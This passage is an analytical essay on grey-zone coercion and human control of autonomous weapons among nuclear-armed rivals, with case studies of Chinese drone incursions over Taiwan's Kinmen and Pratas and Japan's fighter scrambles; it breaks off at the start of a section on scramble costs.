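# Human control of autonomous weapons and escalation risk in grey-zone rivalries between nuclear-armed states

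## Grey-zone coercion, nuclear deterrence and the meaning of human control

Grey-zone coercion is the use or threat of force to pressure another state while staying below the level that state would treat as war. Nuclear-armed states and their allies use it against one another in disputes over borders, islands and airspace, where open war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Analysts apply the term to Russia's dealings with NATO, to China's with Taiwan, Japan and the United States, and to the long contest between India and Pakistan. The aircraft and vessels used for this coercion are increasingly uncrewed.

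A hypothetical case shows the defender's difficulty. A small unarmed drone from a neighbouring state flies a few kilometres into the airspace of a country with a nuclear-armed ally, circles over a coastal radar for twenty minutes and flies home. The defender can send up two fighters, which costs far more than the drone's flight and requires two pilots to inspect an unmanned aircraft. It can shoot the drone down, perhaps with a missile worth more than the target, and risk debris hitting the houses below. Or it can protest, and the neighbour will say that a weather drone lost its way and send another the following week.

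People who discuss such encounters often confuse whether anyone there is physically at risk with whether a person decides to use force. The difference is important, but it is easier to see after the older ideas about coercion and nuclear weapons, most of which date from a time when nearly every intruder had a crew.

### Small steps

"The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, illustrates grey-zone tactics with a child who has been forbidden to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dangles both feet in, and nobody objects. The child then stands up and wades further and further out, and soon the parent is shouting at the child not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this "salami tactics" because the challenger takes one slice at a time, and no single slice is worth a fight.

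A challenger can erode a commitment gradually because nobody can define one down to the last detail. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody can say exactly where that threshold lies. A challenger finds it by probing, for example by flying over the border with an excuse ready, such as a pilot's mistake or an officer who acted without orders. If the other side reacts, the excuse lets the challenger retreat without appearing to. If the other side does nothing, the flights continue and eventually amount to a right of way.

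Uncrewed craft make it easier to excuse an incursion as an accident, because navigation links do fail and a captured drone has no crew to tell interrogators what the orders were.

A state also gains an advantage by intruding with its coastguard or a militia instead of its navy. A coastguard cutter is a police vessel, so a navy that fires on one appears to be the side that made the dispute a military one. China's maritime militia consists largely of fishing crews who take direction from the state and can pass for civilians when that is useful. Masahiro Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, lists the use of paramilitary forces, local probes in disputed territory and proxy wars as the safest moves for a nuclear power with the weaker army.

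Instead of advancing in small steps, some challengers attempt a fait accompli, a quick seizure that leaves the victim to choose between accepting the loss and fighting to reverse it. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, far more than the number of territorial gains states made through threats, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). His later book, *Taking Territory*, as summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), describes how large conquests became rarer after 1945 while small ones persisted, and how the typical challenger now seizes a small area first and then tries to avoid war.

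Drone flights differ from land grabs. An essay in War on the Rocks distinguishes recurring probes, which a challenger calibrates to stay under an alliance's red lines, from a fait accompli that settles a matter in one move, as Egypt did when it nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Drone flights belong with the probes because a drone holds no ground, but repeated flights come to be treated as routine. A defender that launched fighters at the first ten flights may not do so for the hundredth, newspapers lose interest, and a government that finally shoots one down has to explain why it tolerated the others.

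The method can fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba without noticing how little more the Americans would tolerate, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would stay below the threshold for an American response. For a state that cannot enforce a vague commitment every time, he suggested a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, because an intruder who knows that one flight in twenty will meet a missile has to consider that risk on every flight.

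### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that nuclear weapons may encourage small provocations instead of deterring them. If each of two rivals could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, neither gains anything by launching first, and strategists call the balance stable. But if both governments know that nuclear war makes no sense for either of them, fear of it no longer deters them from a smaller war. This is called the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level produces instability at lower levels of violence.

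Snyder had Europe in mind. Western governments believed the Soviet bloc had the stronger conventional forces, and NATO relied on an American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, carrying out the threat would have led to the United States' own destruction, and the Soviet bloc's conventional advantage mattered again.

Kroenig and Trager (2015) model the argument as a small game in their draft paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. State 1 holds a share *q* of a disputed good. It can start a conventional war, which it wins with probability *p* at a cost *c*. If it does, both states then choose at the same time whether to launch nuclear weapons. A first strike by State 1 disarms the enemy with probability *b* and costs State 1 *n*(1 − *b*), so the cost falls as *b* rises. State 1 gains from a conventional war if *p* − *c*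 is greater than *q*. It will keep the war conventional only if *p* − *c* is also greater than the value of striking first, *b* − *n*(1 − *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.4, *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.1 and *n* is 10, and that State 2 has no promising first strike of its own. A conventional war is then worth 0.5 to State 1, more than the 0.4 it already has. If a first strike has a 90% chance of working, its value is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, so State 1 attacks with conventional forces and does not launch its missiles. If the chance is 99%, the value is 0.89, and State 1 would go on to launch. State 2 would expect this and launch at the same moment rather than wait. Both states would end up worse off than before the dispute, so State 1 never starts the conflict.

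The two researchers then looked at pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They mainly measured a pair's stability by whether each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. The move from an unstable to a stable pair was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as war. The sample had only 46 such disputes, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

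S. Paul Kapur, a scholar of the India–Pakistan conflict, thought that Snyder's logic was the opposite of what happens in South Asia. As Kurita sets out the objection, Pakistan has the weaker conventional forces, so if nuclear escalation really were out of the question, India could answer each raid in Kashmir with a major offensive, and Pakistan would be foolish to raid. Pakistan can risk the raids only because a large Indian offensive might end in nuclear use. On this view, nuclear weapons embolden the challenger, which uses them as a shield, rather than steadying both sides.

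Snyder's challenger is bold because nuclear war has become unthinkable, whereas Kapur's is bold because nuclear war is still thinkable. The figures from Kroenig and Trager cannot settle which of them is right, because both theories predict more disputes after a weaker state acquires missiles able to reach its rival. Those missiles turn the pair from unstable to stable, as in Snyder's theory, and also give the weaker state the shield that Kapur describes.

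Both forms of the paradox are open to doubt. It led NATO to fear an invasion of Western Europe that never came, and Pakistan was sponsoring low-level violence against India long before it had a bomb. Kurita nonetheless thinks Kapur's version fits most current rivalries, because most pit a challenger with weaker conventional forces against a stronger defender of the status quo. Kurita makes an exception for the recent rivalry between the United States and China.

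This dispute matters to a government deciding whether to fire at a drone. Under Snyder's logic, it can fire without much worry, since both sides know that destroying a drone is a long way from nuclear war. Under Kapur's, the intruder is counting on the government's fear of what might follow. Kurita adds a qualification that ought to reassure the defender, which is that a challenger does not want nuclear war either, so its threats can hardly deter a proportionate reply. Shooting down an intruding drone over one's own territory is among the most proportionate replies available.

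### Brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, each side raises a shared risk of war, and the first to lose its nerve loses the contest. Neither side has to be willing to start a nuclear war deliberately, only to begin something that might end in one. Schelling's example was West Berlin, which the Western powers could not have held by fighting. He wrote that they threatened instead to start a process that could quickly get out of hand. The threat could work without hurting the Soviet Union more than the West, just as a pedestrian who crosses against the lights can make a lorry stop even though the pedestrian would be hurt more.

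The advantage in such a contest goes to the side that can leave the next dangerous move to its opponent. According to Schelling, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev liked to remark that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either, he replied, no, but you are the ones who have to cross a frontier. Schelling advised governments to leave the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a term he borrowed from accident law.

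A drone over the border puts the burden of escalation on the defender. It is already in the air, nobody aboard can lose their nerve, and the defender must use force against it to change the situation. But the sender risks little, because none of its own people can die in the encounter, so the flight is a weak signal of resolve. It works well as a nuisance, since a defender that resists would seem to be overreacting, but less well as a demonstration that the sender will run risks.

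### Signals and tripwires

Governments probe each other partly because they cannot see each other's resolve. Statements reveal little, since a bluffing state would make the same ones. A costly signal is an act whose expense or risk a bluffer would not accept. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to send one.

A leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. Because the money is gone whatever happens next, it does not change the choice between fighting and giving way, and shows only that the leader cared enough to spend it. A leader can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later if a threat turns out to be empty. Fearon was thinking mainly of the domestic public, which may punish a leader who openly makes a promise and then backs down.

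In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average when they tie their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, because a leader who cannot back down without a heavy penalty will sometimes have to fight. Fearon found it puzzling that real governments do sometimes bluff. Branislav Slantchev argued that the distinction between the two signals is less sharp for military moves. Moving forces costs money, but it also changes what will happen if the other side attacks, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once.

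The clearest case of a military move that ties hands is the tripwire, a small force whose deaths would be expected to draw its country into a war. West Berlin was again the model. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops in the city could do against the Soviet army, and answered bluntly that they could die, in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether soldiers' deaths really make the public more willing to go to war.

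According to slides on Altman's research, published by the analysis firm NSI (2018), tripwires are often the best tool against a fait accompli, and a clear statement of policy is not enough by itself. The slides also list the drawbacks of tripwires. Putting troops on a contested island can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself. Troops from a small ally may not deter anybody, while American troops may not be worth the risk and cost.

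When a government replaces crewed patrol aircraft with drones, the patrol still sinks some costs, though fewer, since much of a drone's appeal is that it is cheap. But the patrol loses most of its power to tie the government's hands. A drone cannot be a tripwire because nobody will die if the other side shoots. A leader could still promise in public to avenge a drone, but the commitment would then come from the promise rather than the patrol. Likewise, when an intruder sends a cheap flight that risks nobody, it gives the defender very little evidence of how far the sender would go.

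### Human presence and human control

In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, explained that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a recent article, quotes him as saying "I like the man in the loop," particularly on an aircraft that would carry nuclear weapons. His remark links having a crew aboard with human control over weapons, but either is possible without the other. People would still decide whether to release each weapon from a bomber that pilots flew from the ground, while a fully crewed bomber could carry a missile that picks its own target.

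Human presence means that people are physically at risk where the encounter takes place. Human control means that a person makes, or can stop, the decision to use force. Every combination of the two exists, or could:

| | A person makes or can stop the decision | Nobody makes or can stop the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **People at risk on the spot** | Crewed fighter: the pilot may die, and the pilot decides whether to fire | Crewed ship whose defences fire automatically, too fast for the sailors to intervene |
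| **Nobody on board** | Remotely flown drone: an operator, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, decides whether to fire | Autonomous drone that circles an area until its software finds a target and attacks it |

Researchers at the American policy institute RAND used a version of this grid for a wargame they published in 2020. The grid is useful because its rows and columns bear on different dangers. Tripwires and most hand-tying signals depend on the row, since they need somebody who might be killed. Software mistakes and shots that no government meant to order depend on the column. Putting sailors back on ships therefore does not address the danger from automatic guns, and the drones that now cross borders would still have no pilots aboard if autonomous weapons were banned.

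Military writers describe the columns in more detail using the idea of a loop, the cycle of detecting, choosing and attacking a target. With a person *in* the loop, each attack needs that person's approval. A person *on* the loop supervises and can stop a weapon that can attack by itself. When people are *out* of the loop, they have no part in the attack after they activate the weapon.

On-the-loop supervision is hard to classify. It formally counts as human control because a person can stop the weapon. But a warship's close-in guns may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, and a supervisor who needs longer than that to understand the situation has only nominal control. Official policy does not always require a person in the loop either. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could cover all three arrangements.

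An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Most of the drones in recent incidents between nuclear-armed rivals did not meet this definition. A crew on the ground was flying the American Reaper that went down in the Black Sea in 2023 after a Russian fighter struck its propeller. Many of the cheap long-range drones that Russia launches follow a route to a point that somebody chose before take-off. Their flight is partly autonomous, because software keeps them level and on course. Press reports often use "autonomous" for any aircraft with a good autopilot, so readers have to check each time what the machine was doing by itself.

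This could change, in large part because of jamming. A remotely flown drone needs a radio link, and if an enemy cuts it, the drone goes home, crashes or carries on alone. An article in PRISM (2026), a journal of the US Department of War, discusses how electronic warfare may push armed forces towards full autonomy despite their present rules. The same machine can also have different autonomy settings. Players in the RAND wargame switched their systems between settings to show resolve, and an opponent would have had trouble seeing which setting was on.

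Whether leaders use force more readily when none of their own people are at risk is still an open question, and RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (July 2026) describes the effect of uncrewed systems as unclear. A leader might send drones where they would never have sent pilots, but might also let the loss of a drone pass without retaliating.

### Inadvertent escalation

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) defines escalation, following RAND, as a rise in the intensity or geographic extent of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A state can therefore escalate a conflict by crossing a threshold it does not know exists.

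SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, classifies escalation by the intent of the escalating side. Escalation is deliberate when the state intends it. It is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act, as when a drone loses its link and drifts over a border. It is inadvertent when the state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to count as escalation. For example, a government may send a drone to photograph a missile base, as it has done every month for a year, and find that in a tense week the other side takes the flight for the first stage of an attack. The defender cannot easily tell this drone from one that drifted over the border.

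Johnson starts from the political scientist Barry Posen's account of inadvertent escalation, which traced it to offensive military doctrine, the confusion of war and the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another. Johnson argues that AI makes the problem worse by adding rungs to the ladder that strategists use to picture escalation. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's version had 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out nuclear war, and it helped only if both sides knew roughly which rung they were on. Shooting down a drone looks like a new rung, more serious than a warning and less serious than killing a pilot, but rivals have not agreed how much less serious it is.

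Among nuclear powers, the worst misreadings would involve equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A drone loitering over an Iskander battery may be looking for a conventional launcher that has been firing on a city. The battery's commander has no immediate way to know that, and if the warheads in store are nuclear, the drone is threatening part of Russia's deterrent. SIPRI's researchers expect military AI to shorten the time between detecting a threat and responding to it, which would leave the commander less time to find out what the drone is targeting.

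## Chinese drones over Taiwan's outlying islands, 2022–2026

Taiwan governs several small islands that lie much closer to China than to Taiwan itself. Kinmen is 2 km from the Chinese coast, opposite the city of Xiamen, and nearly 200 km from Taiwan's main island. Matsu lies further north along the same coast. Pratas, which both governments call Dongsha, is in the South China Sea, more than 400 km from Taiwan. China claims all of these islands, as well as Taiwan itself. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but the United States might fight to defend it, so a clash over one of these islands could lead to fighting between two nuclear powers.

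### Kinmen, 2022

In August 2022, China held large military exercises in response to a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Small drones began appearing over Kinmen the same month. *How Taiwan Botched a Plan to Counter Chinese Drones* (Saunders and Lih, 2026), an investigation for the news site Domino Theory, describes them as consumer models that civilians in Xiamen flew for fun and used for filming. One video shows the faces of two Taiwanese soldiers, one of whom throws pebbles at the drone, knowing he has no permission to shoot. There were reports that some of the drones were military, but the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, could not verify this.

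Until 30 August, Taiwan's troops had fired only warning flares, which the Taipei Times (2022) attributed to a wish not to raise tensions further. At about 4:23 that afternoon, soldiers on three islets, Dadan, Erdan and Shiyu, each spotted a commercial drone in a restricted area and fired shots to drive the drones off. The army also published a four-step procedure: fire flares, report to superiors, expel the drone and finally shoot it down (European chamber of commerce in Taipei (ECCT), *Army publishes response process to drone intrusions*). On 1 September troops brought down a drone for the first time. According to Saunders and Lih, the harassment quickly stopped.

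Because the drones had no pilots, both sides could act with less risk. People in Xiamen could fly over a garrison and lose at most a drone. The soldiers could fire without killing anyone, and Beijing would have had trouble presenting a broken quadcopter as a reason for war. But the lack of a pilot also made restraint harder to defend at home. A government that holds fire against a fighter jet can say that it spared a life and perhaps avoided a war, whereas Taiwan's government had to explain why its soldiers had thrown pebbles at a drone. Legislators from the ruling party applauded the shots of 30 August and demanded standard procedures for future incursions.

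### What counts as a first strike

On 5 October 2022 Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, changed the stated threshold for using force. Taiwan had always said it would not strike first, meaning that it would wait for China to fire shells or missiles. Chiu told legislators that because China was now using "means like drones", Taiwan would view any crossing by aircraft or vessels as a first strike, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Redefining First Strike* (2022). When a legislator asked whether this covered every kind of Chinese aircraft, Chiu said yes but did not say what Taiwan would do about it, the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

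Six days later Chiu made clear that uncrewed aircraft counted too, if they were "physical entities" inside Taiwan's airspace, which Taiwan News gives as extending 12 nautical miles from the coast. In *National Defense Minister Redefines 'First Strike'*, a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, he says that Taiwan would respond to a drone in self-defence, and agrees that war would begin once one side had struck and the other had struck back.

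Chiu set a precise boundary but left the consequence of crossing it vague, which kept Taiwan free not to fire. Schelling had expected the threshold of a commitment to be the vague part. But Chiu's definition treats a hobbyist's quadcopter the same as a bomber, and probably few people in Beijing believed that Taiwan would go to war over a quadcopter. A limit of twelve nautical miles (about 22 km) around Kinmen would also take in Xiamen. Troops on Kinmen instead use restricted areas close to their outposts.

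### Flights that stayed outside the threshold

In April 2023 a TB-001, a large Chinese drone that can carry weapons, flew around Taiwan's main island, and in March 2025 another long-range drone made a similar circuit. Both passed through Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ), the area beyond national airspace where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves. TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* explains that Taiwan has no law-enforcement authority there. Taiwan can watch an aircraft in the zone but may intercept it only once it enters national airspace. It must therefore either let the drone pass unwatched or send something to watch it, which costs far more than the drone's flight.

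In July 2024 a Chinese military drone flew close enough to Matsu's airport to disrupt flights, but did not enter Matsu's airspace. Nobody was aboard the drone, but a collision could have killed people on an airliner. An airport can hardly ignore that risk, whoever sent the drone. Taiwan had the same problem on its main island on 8 September 2026, when a drone of unknown origin entered the no-fly area around Ching Chuan Kang air base. SETN's *無人機闖清泉崗！8架經國號戰機轉降新竹、2民航機受影響*, a Taiwanese television report, says that the air force closed the airfield, that eight fighters on night training were diverted to Hsinchu, and that two airliners were delayed. The drone left at about eight in the evening, and the military handed the case to the police.

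Taiwan has mostly ignored the balloons. The Institute for the Study of War reports that dozens have drifted through its airspace in recent years, including 13 in roughly the first three weeks of January 2026. They probably carried surveillance equipment, but they fly too high to intercept easily, and Taiwan does not consider them military aircraft. Infobae's *Taiwán detecta 24 aeronaves militares chinas cerca de la isla* (2026) mentioned two more that Taiwan tracked in a single day in November. Ignoring a balloon does Taiwan little harm, but a balloon is arguably also a physical entity in its airspace, so each one that passes without a response slightly weakens the 2022 definition.

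### Pratas, January 2026

On 17 January 2026, a Chinese reconnaissance drone entered the airspace of Pratas, the first military flight to meet Chiu's definition of a first strike. According to Ocon (2026), in *Weekly Security Review*, the island's garrison detected the drone at 05:41 and began radioing warnings. The drone was inside the airspace by 05:44 and had left by 05:48. An unnamed Taiwanese security official identified it as a WZ-7, a large high-altitude surveillance aircraft. The Institute for the Study of War said the flight was possibly the first confirmed violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace by the Chinese military in decades.

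Taiwan did not fire at the drone and probably could not have hit it. The defence ministry said that the drone flew beyond the range of the garrison's weapons. The garrison's best anti-aircraft weapons are 40 mm guns and Stinger missiles, which are designed to hit low-flying targets. A fighter flying from the main island at 1,000 km an hour would have needed at least 24 minutes to arrive, but the episode lasted only seven. The ministry could only broadcast radio warnings, put the garrison on higher alert and protest afterwards that China's behaviour was "highly provocative and irresponsible".

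The Chinese military's Southern Theater Command said the drone had been on "normal flight training" near "China's Dongsha Island" (Pratas) and that the flight was "entirely justified and lawful". The dispute is over who owns Pratas, not where the drone flew. If the island belongs to China, a Chinese drone over it is not intruding, and a Taiwanese missile fired at it would be the first use of force. Beijing describes its coastguard patrols in the same way. *Fujian Coast Guard Conducts Routine Law-enforcement Patrols in the Waters near Kinmen* (2026), a notice published by China Military in June, presented the patrols as protecting the lives and property of fishermen on both sides of the strait. Taiwan's coastguard described a similar patrol, east of the main island, as "fake law enforcement, real harassment".

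Pratas suits a test of this kind partly because it has no permanent civilian population, so a mistake there would be unlikely to kill anyone but soldiers and coastguards. The Institute for the Study of War adds that Beijing probably expects both Taiwan and the United States to hesitate before risking a war over so small a place. Kinmen is close enough to Xiamen that anyone there with a shop-bought drone can reach it, and Beijing can say that the flight had nothing to do with the state. Taiwan cannot easily shoot at drones over either island, because a drone over Pratas can stay out of range and a stray bullet at Kinmen could land on the Chinese side.

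The January flight over Pratas may have been reconnaissance rather than a test. The Liberty Times reporter 黃 (2026), in *中國海警襲擾東沙》 機船齊出動 漁船違法採捕*, notes that the drone came just as the garrison was preparing for live-fire training, which a reconnaissance drone might be sent to observe. Taiwan also has to allow for a landing, because a drone that flew over Pratas an hour before one would look much like the January drone. In November 2026 Chinese forces rehearsed landings in a bay in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and a security official quoted in The Korea Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026) said the drill was practice for "the swift seizure of small islands".

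### Who may order fire

In October 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense set out in its *ROC National Defense Report 2025* when troops may shoot down drones. Chung, in the South China Morning Post, lists four steps: identification and monitoring, alert and notification, safety confirmation, and defensive firing. The army's 2022 steps began with flares to warn the drone away. Under the new rules, soldiers instead use flares or sirens to alert the units around them, then engage the drone with jammers or light weapons, according to The Independent's *New rules allow Taiwanese troops to shoot down drones*.

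The procedure also specifies who decides how to respond, according to UDN's *無人機入侵國軍營區、機場不到1年破千餘架次 抓不到操作者*, a news report on a July 2026 review by Taiwan's state auditors. Soldiers who identify a drone report it up the chain of command as far as the ministry's joint operations command centre. In an emergency, the base commander may order troops to fire. The base also informs the police, who look for the operator.

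On Kinmen the emergency clause probably matters more than the chain of command. A consumer drone flying at a typical 15 metres a second crosses 2 km in a little over two minutes. By the time a report has passed through several headquarters, the drone may have taken its pictures and be flying back. Letting a base commander decide avoids this delay, but it also means that an officer who has seen only one drone can create an incident that the government in Taipei did not want.

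Taiwan has been moving cautiously towards more delegation. The Taipei Times (2024) reported in July that the military would issue rules-of-engagement cards to selected combat troops, to test how well they could function without tight control. According to Ocon, commanders on Pratas may fire back at potential enemy troops if they lose communications with the main island. In all of these arrangements a person decides whether to shoot, so there is human control in the sense of the previous section, but Taiwan has had to settle how senior that person should be.

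### The counter-drone system that Kinmen did not get

Jamming can stop a remotely flown drone without a shot that Beijing could complain about, so it should be an easy choice. After the events of 2022, the defence ministry wanted a round-the-clock system on Kinmen and Matsu that would detect drones as they left the Chinese coast and disable them before they could film anything. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that the plan would cost NT$4.35 billion (US$143 million). Four years later, Taiwan still does not have the system. Saunders and Lih traced the reasons through tenders, government reports and product specifications.

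On 15 September 2022 the ministry invited the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, a government weapons laboratory, and Tron Future, a four-year-old start-up, to a test range on Kinmen. The institute brought prototypes of handheld jamming guns. The ministry gave Tron Future a first contract, improperly using a research fund with an annual budget of NT$76 million, and spent at least NT$22 million before terminating it in November 2023. Bidding for a second contract began the next month, and more than two years of failed acceptance tests followed. Saunders and Lih conclude that the ministry relied on verbal assurances and paid for capabilities it knew the companies did not yet have, while the civilian overseers were absent or easily satisfied.

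The delay was hard to see from outside. In September 2025 a Tron Future representative told the defence publisher Janes (2025) that a first batch of 13 systems was ready for delivery in October, and Janes understood that several would go to Kinmen. In July 2026 the ministry told the legislature it intended to cancel the second contract and give soldiers on Kinmen and Matsu handheld jamming guns instead.

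Taiwan's domestic politics have made the gap harder to close. In June, 方 (2026), in *中國灰色地帶壓迫》強化東沙防衛 我發展「島嶼防衛系統」* in the Liberty Times, reported that the opposition-controlled legislature had cut 635 sets of portable counter-drone equipment from a special defence budget. Opposition legislators also moved to freeze the army's and navy's ordinary funds for such equipment until the ministry explained itself. They had some reason to, since the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, had already demanded that the military correct the failings of its counter-drone programme.

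The record of the fixed jammers that Taiwan has managed to install, mostly at bases and airfields, suggests what similar systems might have done on the outlying islands. From January to November 2025, their radars detected 1,238 drones and their crews jammed 276 of them, according to UDN's report on the auditors' review. None of these cases led to a drone's operator or a captured drone, so Taiwan learned nothing from jamming about who was flying them. The auditors did not say that the drones were Chinese, and some surely belonged to local hobbyists. The jammers also do not cover a frequency band that Chinese manufacturers have used since 2023.

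Jamming may not work against newer drones. The OECD's *Taiwan's Drone Defense System Fails to Counter New AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists drones that navigate by AI and drones on fibre-optic cables among those the Taiwanese system cannot stop. Neither kind needs a radio link. Domino Theory had reported earlier that Taiwan's military had bought no interceptors from Tron Future, so the company's equipment could not have shot such drones down either. Against them, soldiers on Kinmen would be able only to do nothing, fire a flare or fire a rifle, as in 2022.

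### The record of sorties

Taiwan's defence ministry publishes a daily count of Chinese military aircraft near the island, and the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, compiles the counts. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports 294 sorties for the month, the highest monthly total of the year, of which 202 entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ). The daily count reached 49 on 2 November, also the year's highest, and was zero on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. The totals combine drones with fighters, bombers and helicopters, so they do not show how many of the sorties were uncrewed.

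| Sorties near Taiwan | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 589 | 555 | 173 |
| September | 447 | 444 | 255 |
| October | 543 | 318 | 232 |
| November | 420 | 402 | 294 |

Chinese aircraft flew 2,558 sorties in the first eleven months of 2026, about half as many as in the same months of 2025, which does not fit well with the usual account of steadily rising pressure. But the flights have not returned to the old pattern, in which both sides treated the median line down the middle of the strait as an informal boundary and crossings were remarkable. In November 2026, a quiet month by recent standards, Chinese aircraft crossed the median line 137 times, on 15 days out of 30.

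At sea, by contrast, Chinese activity has increased. Chinese coastguard ships began regularly entering Kinmen's restricted waters in February 2024 and those around Pratas a year later. The ministry counted 165 coastguard and other official ships around Taiwan in October 2026 (Connell 2026, *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*), whereas no month from January to May had exceeded 46. By the end of October, Taiwan's coastguard had expelled Chinese ships from the waters around Pratas 13 times that year.

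The Institute for the Study of War argues that normalising such incursions makes it harder for Taiwan to recognise a real attack. The sortie record gives this some support. A normal day in 2026 might bring no aircraft or 20, and the year's highest count came on a day for which the ministry announced no Chinese patrol.

### Did restraint invite more flights?

Kinmen is the best evidence that shooting down a drone deterred further flights. Taiwan fired flares for weeks and the drones kept coming, but they stopped after it shot one down. Global Taiwan Institute's *Shrinking the Strait* credits Taiwan's willingness to fire without first proving that the Chinese military was responsible, which meant a civilian label no longer protected the operators. The growth in Chinese coastguard entries also suggests that force was the deterrent, since Taiwan has met those ships with radio warnings and cutters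 but never with gunfire.

One shootdown is a small sample, though, and it came as the tension over Pelosi's visit was fading. The hobbyists may have been losing interest because the videos had already had their effect, or Beijing may have told them to stop before somebody caused a real crisis. The flights may not have ended for good, either. In September 2025, Janes was still describing commercial drones that drop leaflets on Kinmen, although it did not say when this had last happened.

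The Pratas flight is weaker evidence than it looks. The drone crossed a threshold that Taiwan had announced more than three years earlier, and Taiwan did not shoot it down, but this was not restraint if Taiwan had no weapon that could reach the drone. The flight exposed a shortage of weapons. Taiwan's failure to shoot also did not lead to a quick repetition. The Liberty Times chronology of pressure on the island, published in June, lists further coastguard incursions after January but no second drone over Pratas.

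The main difficulty for the claim is that sorties halved even though Taiwan fired at none of these aircraft in 2025 or 2026. The counts follow Beijing's diplomacy more obviously than they follow Taiwan's actions. Connell found only 15 sorties in the five days from 24 September, during and just after the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The week of the November summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen averaged four aircraft a day, and on one of those days the ministry reported a single aircraft and also noted a drone that had spent two and a half hours to the south-west, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta una aeronave y nueve buques chinos* (2026). Connell points out that Beijing has not explained the lulls, so their timing is the only evidence of intent.

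The claim is therefore best supported for cheap drones flown by private citizens who have no orders to keep flying. It is untested for military drones, because Taiwan has never shot one down. It is also untested for coastguard ships, which have crews, so a shot that stopped an incursion might well kill somebody.

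## What it costs Japan to send fighters to meet drones

Taiwan has mostly watched Chinese military drones pass, while Japan sends crewed fighters to meet them. Japan did so in every case that Yasuhiro Kawakami (2025), a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, reviewed in a set of slides. Because Japan is a US treaty ally, a collision during one of these encounters could draw in a second nuclear power, the United States.

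### Where the drones fly

Japan's air force launches fighters when an unknown or foreign military aircraft approaches national airspace. The Joint Staff, the military's central command body, publishes the number of launches by fiscal year, which begins in April. The figures below combine the Ministry of Defense's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2025)* (2026), the drone count in its yearly white paper, *令和8年版 防衛白書* (2026), and the Joint Staff's half-year figures as reported in Patrick's *Japanese fighters scrambled 442 times from April through September 2026* (2026).

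| Fiscal year | All scrambles | Against Chinese aircraft | Publicised occasions with Chinese drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,004 | 722 | 4 |
| 2022 | 778 | 575 | 8 |
| 2023 | 669 | 479 | 8 |
| 2024 | 704 | 464 | 23 |
| 2025 | 595 | 366 | 16 |
| 2026 (April–September) | 442 | 285 | 2 |

The drone column includes aircraft that Japan only presumes to be Chinese. Other counts for 2024 are higher. The Diplomat's *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 30 Times Against Chinese Military Drones in FY2024* (2025) gives 30, apparently because it counts each drone and several flew on the same day.

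In fiscal 2025 the Joint Staff listed 20 drones. Seventeen used the gap between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, which is only 110 km from Taiwan. The other three used the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island. Both gaps contain international airspace, where Chinese aircraft may fly without permission. Japan has made public 49 violations of its own airspace since 1967, and only one involved a drone, a small one that flew near the Senkaku Islands in May 2017. Japan administers these islands, and China claims them as the Diaoyu.

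These numbers count Japan's scrambles, so they are a poor guide to how often China flew. General Yoshihide Yoshida, then chief of the Joint Staff, said in April 2025 that Japan was trying to scramble less "even if the same number of aircraft are flying in", according to The Diplomat (2025). The fall in fiscal 2025 may therefore be partly a result of that policy. The fall did not last. In October 2026 Japan scrambled 94 times against Chinese aircraft, the most in any month since November 2021, and drones of three types flew near the south-western islands, according to UA.News' *Japan scrambled jets 94 times over Chinese aircraft*.

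### What a scramble uses up

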